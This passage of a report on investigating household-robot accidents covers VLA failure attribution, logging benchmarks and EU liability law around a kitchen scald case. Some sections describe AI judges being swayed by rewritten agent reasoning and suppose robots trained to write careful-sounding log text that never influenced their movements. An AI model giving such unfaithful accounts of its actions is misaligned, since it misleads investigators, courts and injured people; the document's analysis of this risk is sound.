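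Canale and Soulis also caution that a change that repairs a run does not necessarily identify the root cause. If the kitchen robot's subtask had been "stop", nobody would have been hurt, but the missing "stop" is not why the gripper went to the kettle.

A changed model version is harder to correct for. Suppose the manufacturer has updated the low-level policy and the new version goes to the jug. The old version might have aimed badly, or it might have ignored the text until the update fixed that. If the new version goes to the kettle, it may do so for a different reason. When the original weights no longer exist, an edited-text test is evidence about the replacement, and the investigator should state this in the report.

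#### Finishing the graph

Suppose the original weights are available, and the gripper goes to the kettle in 44 of 50 runs with the original text, 41 of 50 with "pick up the cup" and 43 of 50 with no text. Differences this small could be chance. The text was not affecting where the gripper went in this scene, so the word "jug" in the original text is not evidence that the arm was aiming for the jug.

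The investigator can now draw the why-because graph. The scald is at the top, and the robot lifting the kettle is below it. One cause of the lift is that the policy reached for the kettle regardless of the subtask text. Another is an unevent, in that no software compared the object in the gripper with the subtask before the arm lifted it. The log shows 1.5 seconds between the gripper closing and the water spilling, so a fast check could have prevented the injury. A slower check, such as one using GPT-4o, would have helped only if the arm had paused until it finished. The investigator would need the manufacturer's training data to find out why the policy favoured kettles.

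### How accurate are people and programs at this?

*VABAR* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial tasks, records robots in a way that makes faults easier to find. Its records separate four steps, each with its own type of failure: estimating the scene from sensor readings (perception), choosing an action from that estimate (decision), acting on the physical world (physical interaction) and checking the result (verification). When one failure leads to another, the researchers blame the earliest one that the record supports. They attributed 56 per cent of failures in sorting cluttered tools to perception, and 96 per cent of those in the harder version of the cable-plugging task to motion.

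These records include the true position of every object and every contact between objects, which only a simulator can supply. In two runs where a robot was packing syringes, this information showed a syringe stuck halfway through the container's lid. The robots also ran programs made of separate skills, so unlike a VLA, they had an estimate of the scene that a recorder could save. *VABAR* reports how often each type of failure occurred but not how often the labels were right.

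*Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026) studies a VLA whose high-level model keeps a written account of its progress. One task was to pick up a radio, press its button and put it down. Without the memory, the subtask text went straight from picking up the radio to placing it on the table, and the arm also skipped the button, so the fault lay in the plan. With the memory, the text correctly called for pressing the button, but the robot usually failed to press it, which suggests a problem with the movement. The memory raised the average success rate across the stages from 30 to 40 per cent. As evidence that the memory helps people find faults, the paper gives only examples like this one. It does not test how often a reader of the log would locate the fault correctly.

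*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 81 failed runs of a simulated household robot that combined a planner with a VLA, and measured agreement between human reviewers. The reviewers checked three AI diagnoses of each failure against the video, the planner's history and the simulator's data. They attributed 21 per cent of failures to planning, 26 per cent to navigation and 53 per cent to handling objects. On a sample of 30 runs, three reviewers all agreed on 26. People can therefore apply such categories consistently when they have nearly complete data, though they could all be wrong about the same run.

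An investigator also needs to know when a failure began, which may be before anyone could see it. In an example from *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a gripper opened too early at 13.7 seconds, but the spill became visible only at 16.4 seconds. ProTracer finds the moments when the gripper or arm changes what it is doing, describes the movement in words and gives the description to a VLM with the matching images. On recordings averaging 12 seconds, its estimate of when the failure began was off by 0.59 seconds on average, and it named the right type of failure 73 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from video alone, was off by 1.32 seconds on average and named the right type 50 per cent of the time. On recordings averaging 54 seconds, ProTracer's average error grew to about 4 seconds and its accuracy on the type of failure fell to 58 per cent.

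*VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) uses only the path of the robot's arm. It divides the workspace into small cubes and scores each by how often failed runs passed through it. Given one failed and one successful run, the resulting map would score the failed run higher about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The map can show an investigator which part of a path to examine first, but it does not identify a cause.

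#### Results from software agents

Studies of software agents come closer to measuring how well someone can find a fault by reading text. Most use collections of failed runs in which annotators have marked the step that caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a range of models could find that step. On transcripts averaging 9 steps, the best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, was right 52 per cent of the time. On transcripts averaging 29 steps, the best was Claude Opus 4.8, at 39 per cent. Naming the responsible agent was easier, with top scores of 67 and 82 per cent respectively. In a robot accident, identifying the agent but not the step would be like knowing that the low-level policy was at fault but not which of its action chunks to examine.

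Fault-finding from logs looks much more accurate in tests with planted faults. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to identify the faulty step from the wording of each log entry. It was right 91 per cent of the time for faults that researchers had inserted and 27 per cent of the time for faults that had arisen naturally. A manufacturer that advertised its diagnostic tool's accuracy would need to disclose which kind of fault the tool was tested on.

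Fuller logs help an investigator locate the fault. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 natural failures, recording each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. With outputs alone, an AI investigator found the decisive step in 17 per cent of cases. Adding the inputs and a description of the system raised this to 30 per cent, and letting the investigator rerun the agents raised it to 33 per cent. This supports storing the exact prompt and images a robot receives along with the text it produces. Human experts also disagreed at first about the decisive step, with agreement of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

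Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, removed parts of a log to see which ones models need to locate an error. In their runs, an agent selects the wrong record early on, and later steps act on that record. Given the full log, five models located the original error in 34 to 97 per cent of cases. When the log kept only standard technical data, such as event types and error codes, the models still detected nearly every failure but located the original error in at most 0.5 per cent of cases. Removing only the entries that showed what the agent had selected reduced the location rate to zero for every model.

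That is good evidence for recording decisions, and subtask text is a robot's nearest equivalent. But in Zhu and Pu's runs, the recorded selection determined what happened next. Because the subtask text did not do so in the kitchen accident, the same kind of entry would have led the investigator towards the wrong explanation.

These studies also use different rules for choosing the fault, so they can reach different answers from the same facts. Wang and colleagues blame the earliest error that the robot failed to recover from. Chen and colleagues blame a later step if it was supposed to catch the error but missed it. If the kitchen robot had included a checker that approved the grasp, the first rule would select the reach for the kettle and the second would select the checker. A why-because graph can include both, so it suits accidents better than a method that has to return one step.

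### Fluent text and first impressions

A logged sentence such as "Take the jug" gives the investigator an explanation before they have looked at any joint angles. People tend to judge later evidence by an account they read early, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The exoskeleton investigators worried about reading the log first for the same reason.

The experimental evidence comes from AI models acting as judges. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes how rewriting an agent's reasoning, but not its actions or observations, can sway a model's verdict on the agent's work. This result is directly relevant if investigators use AI to search long robot logs, but it is only indirect evidence about human investigators.

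Zhu and Pu tested a related danger, that a detailed log leads readers to name a cause it cannot support. They built pairs of runs with different faults but identical visible logs, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. They told the models to give that answer when it applied. With the more detailed logs, Claude Opus 5 still named a single cause 12.5 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44 per cent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max every time. With sparse logs, none of the models named a cause.

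Telling the models to rule out other explanations before answering reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 14 per cent and Claude Opus 5's to zero, but DeepSeek and Qwen did not improve. The instruction also made GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly call the evidence insufficient more often when the log contained the answer, up from 24 per cent of the time to 34 per cent.

*Distilling Instructions into Weights* required a written prediction before each trial of a change to the robot's policy. Human investigators could likewise write down the rival explanations, and the result they would expect if each were true, before they run any test. They could also withhold the recorded text from one team member until that person has studied the images and motor data and written down a provisional cause. In the kitchen accident, that person would first see the gripper close neatly on a kettle's handle, and would have little reason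 to suspect poor aim.

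## Can the log be used to hold someone responsible?

The tests in the kitchen accident found two causes of the scald. The low-level policy reached for the kettle regardless of the subtask text, and no software compared the object in the gripper with the subtask before the arm lifted it. Neither finding establishes who should pay for the man's treatment. The manufacturer may have bought the policy from another company, a manager may have turned down a proposal to add the check, and somebody in the house may have left a boiling kettle next to the jug. If any of these had been different, the man might not have been hurt, so the counterfactual test doesn't show which party is responsible.

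Winfield and colleagues ask safety investigators to find out what happened, why it happened, and what changes would stop it happening again. A common model for answering these questions compares a system's layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident occurs when the holes line up. Investigators try to find all the holes, but a court has to decide whether a particular person or company is legally answerable for the injury, and some holes may be nobody's legal fault.

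### Why air accident investigators leave blame to others

Aviation law separates investigating accidents from assigning blame. The basic rule is in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains. Under that rule, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability" (quoted in *ICAO Laws and Regulations*, 2022, on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) adopts the same principle.

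Prosecutors and courts can still examine the same crash, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires them to do so in separate proceedings. According to SKYbrary's *Regulation 996/2010 on the investigation and prevention of accidents and incidents*, European safety investigators should get immediate and unrestricted access to the accident site, and the law protects certain sensitive records, including cockpit voice recordings. Under Britain's *Civil Aviation (Investigation of Air Accidents and Incidents) Regulations 2018*, an inspector who knowingly discloses a protected record breaks the law, although the ban doesn't cover information in the final report.

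These protections exist largely because people might otherwise keep quiet. A VLA will generate "pick up the water jug" whether or not a judge may read it later. But the manufacturer's staff have a reason to hold back, since they decide what the robot records and know which tests it failed before it went on sale. Keeping an engineer's interview secret would therefore help an investigation more than keeping the robot's text secret.

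The ethical black box is supposed to serve both accident investigation and accountability. But Winfield and colleagues describe accident investigation as entirely separate from blame, and they don't explain how the same log could serve both.

There is a good case for using the log only to learn from incidents. Robots running the same model version share its faults, so a manufacturer that promptly reported one scald could prevent many others. Winfield and colleagues want robot companies to share data as airlines do, including data on near misses. If a robot lifts a kettle instead of a jug and nobody gets hurt, the household might never mention it, and a manufacturer that expected its report to be used in a lawsuit would have little reason to submit one.

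One argument for using the log in court is that the injured man has little other evidence. Air crash investigators can also use wreckage, radar and air traffic recordings, but in a kitchen the log may be the only detailed record. If courts could not see it, the man would have to rely on his memory of a few seconds to dispute what the company's engineers said. Liability also gives the manufacturer a financial reason to fix the policy.

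### What the Machinery Regulation requires

European law will soon require some machines to keep records, though mainly for a third purpose, checking that the machine complies with safety rules. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. According to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* (2025), a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, the regulation takes effect directly, without national legislation.

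Section 1.2.1 of its Annex III sets two recording duties. The first requires a machine's control system to keep a log of interventions, and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on sale, for five years after each upload. The second applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. These machines must record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year. Both records are "exclusively" for showing a national authority, on its reasoned request, that the machine meets the Annex's requirements.

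Three things could keep the kitchen robot's subtask text out of the one-year record. First, the Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is an obvious example. The Regulation doesn't define "household appliance", so a manufacturer could argue that a kitchen robot with Wi-Fi is one too. That argument would be weaker if the same robot were sold to restaurants or care homes.

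It is also unclear whether the phrase "self-evolving" covers the many VLAs that stop learning before they go on sale and change only when the manufacturer sends an update. A narrow reading excludes them, but a broad one includes any behaviour that came from machine learning. EU-OSHA's summary mentions AI modules that use "learning techniques" to ensure safety, which favours the broad reading, but the summary has no legal force.

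The hardest obstacle is the definition of a safety function, which must serve a protective measure designed to remove or reduce a risk. "Pick up the water jug" is an instruction for the arm's work and doesn't protect anyone. A component that stops the arm after a sudden change in force does serve a protective measure, so of the eight entries in the kitchen log, only the last, the safety stop, clearly belongs in the one-year record.

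The model's text could qualify if the manufacturer relied on it to protect people. For example, if the high-level model watches for hands and writes "wait until the hand has moved away", and the robot has no other way of avoiding hands, that line would record a safety-related decision. But if the manufacturer put all the protection in a separate component, which is probably the safer design, it would not have to keep any of the model's text under this duty.

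Section 1.1.9 of the Annex would help an investigator more. It requires the machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of any change to its installed software. That evidence could show whether someone updated the policy between the accident and the tests.

#### Telling the operator what comes next

Section 1.1.6 comes closest to requiring the text itself. Where relevant, an autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". Subtask text describes what the robot will do, and a reasoning chain gives a reason, so a manufacturer might comply by having the robot show both on a screen or read them aloud.

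However, this duty appears in a list of ergonomic principles meant to reduce operators' discomfort and stress. It requires only that operators can understand the message, and it doesn't mention storing it. A VLA could therefore meet the requirement with a clear and plausible reason that had no influence on the arm. An authority that wanted more would have to argue that a misleading explanation fails the purpose of the rule. If that argument succeeded, manufacturers would need intervention tests to show compliance.

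### The AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must report a serious incident to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 if someone has died. It must also investigate the incident, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For a VLA, that would mean keeping the original weights. The Act doesn't list subtask text or reasoning chains among the events to record.

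Most robots will not come under these rules directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on logs and serious incidents, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from a German body for workplace safety and standards, says the change was proposed late and remained contentious for a long time.

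EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* reports that the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, a robot that counts as machinery could be sold for up to 18 months under only the Machinery Regulation's narrower recording duties.

The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component, which helps to decide whether an AI system is high-risk. According to the amendment's preamble, a system that solely provides automation or convenience does not fulfil a safety function. That seems to exclude a planner that chooses which object to fetch. But the definition still includes any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", which covers a policy that lifts boiling kettles by mistake. The Commission could resolve this uncertainty for robots by specifying that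 the log must include the commands sent to any component that moves an arm near people.

### What an injured person can demand

None of these records is meant for the man with the scalded arm, whose rights come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. It covers software as well as physical goods, and makes a manufacturer liable for injury caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires.

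The man still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Chambers' *Defective by Design* points out that this has been hard in practice because manufacturers know far more about their products than the people they injure. To address this, the Directive says that once the man has presented enough to make his claim plausible, the court must require the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets without withholding them from the case. The manufacturer can also request evidence from him, such as video from his phone.

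A court may order a party to present its evidence in a form that is easy to understand. For a robot's log, that could mean plotting the arm's path over the camera images. A manufacturer might instead present the subtask text as the readable version and leave the joint data in an appendix. In the kitchen accident, a judge would then read "water jug" three times before reaching the data that shows where the gripper went.

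If the man can't prove a defect outright, the court must presume one in any of four situations.

| Ground for presuming a defect | How it might arise in the kitchen accident |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | The company has the camera images but does not produce them |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The arm lacks a protective stop that the law requires |
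| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use | The man asked for the jug and the robot lifted a boiling kettle |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect is likely | The man's experts cannot establish why the policy reaches for kettles |

The court must also presume that a proven defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect. In the fourth situation, it can presume the causal link as well. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions, so a good log is useful to the company too. If the log's camera images showed that somebody had knocked the robot's arm into the kettle, the company could use them in its defence. A company with no log would have little evidence to rebut a presumption based on the difficulty of proof.

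The Directive gives the man three years to sue from the day he knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible, but under the Machinery Regulation the record of safety decisions has to be kept for only one year. A manufacturer could lawfully delete the record before the claim arrived and then say it had nothing to disclose. The man's lawyer should therefore demand within days of the accident that the manufacturer preserve the log.

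The word "exclusively" probably limits the reason for keeping those records, not their use in civil courts, since the Directive makes no exception for such logs. A manufacturer might also argue that the word keeps them out of civil courts, and no court has had the chance to decide.

The right to disclosure covers existing evidence but not clearly an intervention test that nobody has run. The man's expert would need the model's weights to run one, and the manufacturer would call those a trade secret. A court could let an independent laboratory test the model on the manufacturer's premises.

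#### A deadline in December 2026

The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the EU recently corrected the date in the original text. A robot sold in 2025 stays under the old rules even if it scalds someone in 2028.

This law is a directive, so each of the 27 member states must write it into national law by 9 December. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first national adoption around the start of 2026. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many states were making little progress. The German government approved a bill in December 2025, but the *PLD implementation tracker* describes the disclosure duties and presumptions as particularly challenging for German law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally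 cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

In its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Wolf Theiss expects procedures to differ somewhat between countries. The same log might therefore be easier to obtain in one member state than in another. The firm also expects a wait for court decisions, since the rules cover only new products.

#### Britain and the United States

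According to CMS, Northern Ireland has to implement the new Directive, while the rest of the UK keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987. That Act also makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it lacks the new presumptions. An injured person in England would rely on ordinary court procedure to obtain a robot's log.

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Each side can demand the other's documents before trial, and a judge can penalise a party that fails to preserve electronic evidence. The federal rule on car recorders does not cover household robots, so a manufacturer may have had no duty to create the record. A jury can also add punitive damages, as the Benavides verdict showed, so mishandling data can cost a company much more.

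### Whose case does the text help?

Either side can use the same line of text. The arm lifts the kettle in every row of this table.

| Recorded text | The manufacturer's argument | The injured man's argument |
|---|---|---|
| "pick up the water jug" | The robot understood the request, and a supplier's policy went wrong | The robot did not carry out its own command |
| "pick up the kettle" | The request was unclear or the man misspoke | The robot chose a dangerous object that nobody had asked for |
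| "the kettle may be hot, pick up the kettle" | The robot took account of the heat | The system had detected the danger and went ahead |
| None | Nothing shows a bad decision | The company chose to sell a robot that leaves no explanation |

The new Directive favours the man in the first row's case. The manufacturer is liable for the whole robot, including any component integrated within its control, so a correct plan is no defence. The man also doesn't need to show that the text influenced the arm. A robot that receives "pick up the water jug" and lifts a boiling kettle is less safe than its owner is entitled to expect, whether it ignored the text or misread the scene. The mismatch between the text and the action is much better evidence that the robot was defective than it is of what caused the defect.

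The cause matters more in disputes between companies. The maker of a defective component is also liable, and a manufacturer that has paid the man can try to recover the money from that maker. The supplier of the policy could avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the whole robot, for example because the high-level model sent commands in a form absent from the policy's training data. Both companies would then need the text as sent and as received, along with tests of whether the policy followed it.

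A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult to argue here, because researchers have published many tests in which VLAs reached for a familiar object instead of the one in the instruction, and a company that sells such a model could run the same tests. Under the Directive, a later update that makes the robot reach for the jug does not by itself prove that the old version was defective.

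The third row is the most likely to mislead, because "The kettle may be hot" sounds like an admission that the company knew of the danger. A model wrote the sentence, no employee saw it, and it may have had no effect on the movement. It does show that the robot's cameras and software could recognise the hazard, which supports an argument that the manufacturer could have built in a check.

### The operator in the crumple zone

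A person who supervises a robot may fare worse than either company. Winfield and colleagues quote the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the people operating a machine are blamed for something they only partly controlled. Their taking the blame protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, although both the operator's inattention and the software's design contributed to the death.

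Recorded text could make this worse. Suppose a care worker oversees a kitchen robot with a screen that shows each subtask, and the robot picks up a kettle and burns a resident. The log may show that "pick up the kettle" appeared on the screen before the arm moved, and a lawyer could ask why the care worker didn't press stop. But a system like Hi Robot can produce a new line every second, and in the kitchen accident only 2.1 seconds passed between the subtask and the gripper closing. The text in that accident named the jug, so even an operator who read every line would have had no warning.

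The log is also much clearer about people than about the network. It holds the user's exact words and the moment someone pressed a button, while the policy's reason for choosing the kettle is encoded in billions of numbers. An investigator who reports what the log shows most clearly will tend to report human mistakes.

The law gives operators some protection. The Machinery Regulation's section on planned actions also directs manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", so a company should not be able to comply with that section by making someone read a stream of subtasks all day. Under the Product Liability Directive, a third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. If a care worker's mistake and a defective robot policy together caused a resident's burn, the resident could claim the full amount from the manufacturer.

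That protection is weaker when the operator is hurt. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, and the manufacturer could search the log of that person's commands for a mistake. The Directive also does not cover whether an employer may discipline the care worker.

### Who holds the log, and who shapes the text?

In most designs, the manufacturer decides what the robot records, where the data go and who can open them. Under the laws above, a national authority can get access on request and an injured person can seek it through a court, but none of those provisions gives owners direct access to their own robot's log. European data protection law gives people a right to copies of their personal data, which should cover recordings of their voice but may not cover gripper positions or action chunks.

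An outside copy of the log's latest hash would reveal later changes, but it would not give anyone access to the log. An independent body could hold a copy of the encrypted log and release it to the owner, the manufacturer and any investigator on the same terms, so that nobody would have to ask a possible defendant for the evidence.

Storing the log independently doesn't help if the manufacturer shaped its text before the robot left the factory. Once courts read these logs, a company has a reason to train its model to write sentences that sound careful. The model might learn to add "checking that the user's hand is clear" before every grasp. If the training rewarded only the sentence, the log would look careful but the arm would move as it did before.

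There is no public evidence that a manufacturer has trained a robot to write logs that make its actions sound safer than they were, but this could happen without any plan to deceive. Engineers choose which example texts to train on and might drop the ones that sound alarming. A legal department might ask them to remove the word "hot" from a kitchen robot's examples. Automated graders, which developers already use to improve reasoning text, may also favor careful wording. Any of these would make the log read better without making the robot safer.

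A court could look for this by ordering disclosure of the texts used in training and the instructions given to graders. An intervention test on the sentence itself is more direct. If an expert puts a hand in the scene and the robot still writes that the hand is clear, or if deleting the sentence never changes the movement, the sentence should carry no weight as evidence of care. A regulator could also require these test results before sale, when the company doesn't yet know which sentence will matter in court.

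Some manufacturers may prefer to produce no text. The disclosure rules cover only evidence that exists, and a model that reasons in numbers leaves nothing a jury could read. The fourth presumption weakens that strategy to some extent, because an injured person can more easily show excessive difficulty when nobody can explain the robot. A firm duty to record would be more reliable, since it would not depend on a lawsuit.

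### Nobody to call

After a robot accident in a private home, usually no independent body reads the log. According to Winfield and colleagues, an English care home could report an accident to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates care in England, or to the Health and Safety Executive, which covers workplaces. A family with a robot at home might have nobody to contact but the manufacturer.

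The US National Transportation Safety Board has the most relevant experience because it has investigated several crashes of automated cars, but its work is limited to transport. Under the EU's machinery rules, national authorities can request records to check compliance, but they have no general duty to explain an individual accident to the person it hurt. The Commission has to carry over the AI Act's incident rules to machinery, and those rules leave the first investigation to the company itself.

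Winfield and colleagues want existing regulators to set up robot branches and start recording every accident and near miss. For each investigation, they propose a team with an independent leader, independent experts on robots and on how people use them, a senior manager from the accident site and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The manager and engineer know things the others don't, but they work for organisations that could have to pay compensation. For a VLA, the team would also need someone able to run intervention tests without the manufacturer's help, and a legal right to the original weights.

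Such a body could ease the conflict between learning and accountability by releasing some evidence and protecting the rest. American law offers a partial model. It bars the NTSB's accident reports, including their findings on probable cause, from lawsuits for damages, but allows the factual reports of the agency's investigators. A robot investigation could likewise release the raw log to both sides in a lawsuit, and protect the interviews with engineers and the team's opinions on cause. The household's conversations also deserve protection. They are the part of the log most like the pilots' conversations that aviation law shields, because the speakers did not expect a court to hear them.

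This division would work only if recording were compulsory. Otherwise, a manufacturer that feared the courts could stop logging, and safety investigators would lose the evidence too.
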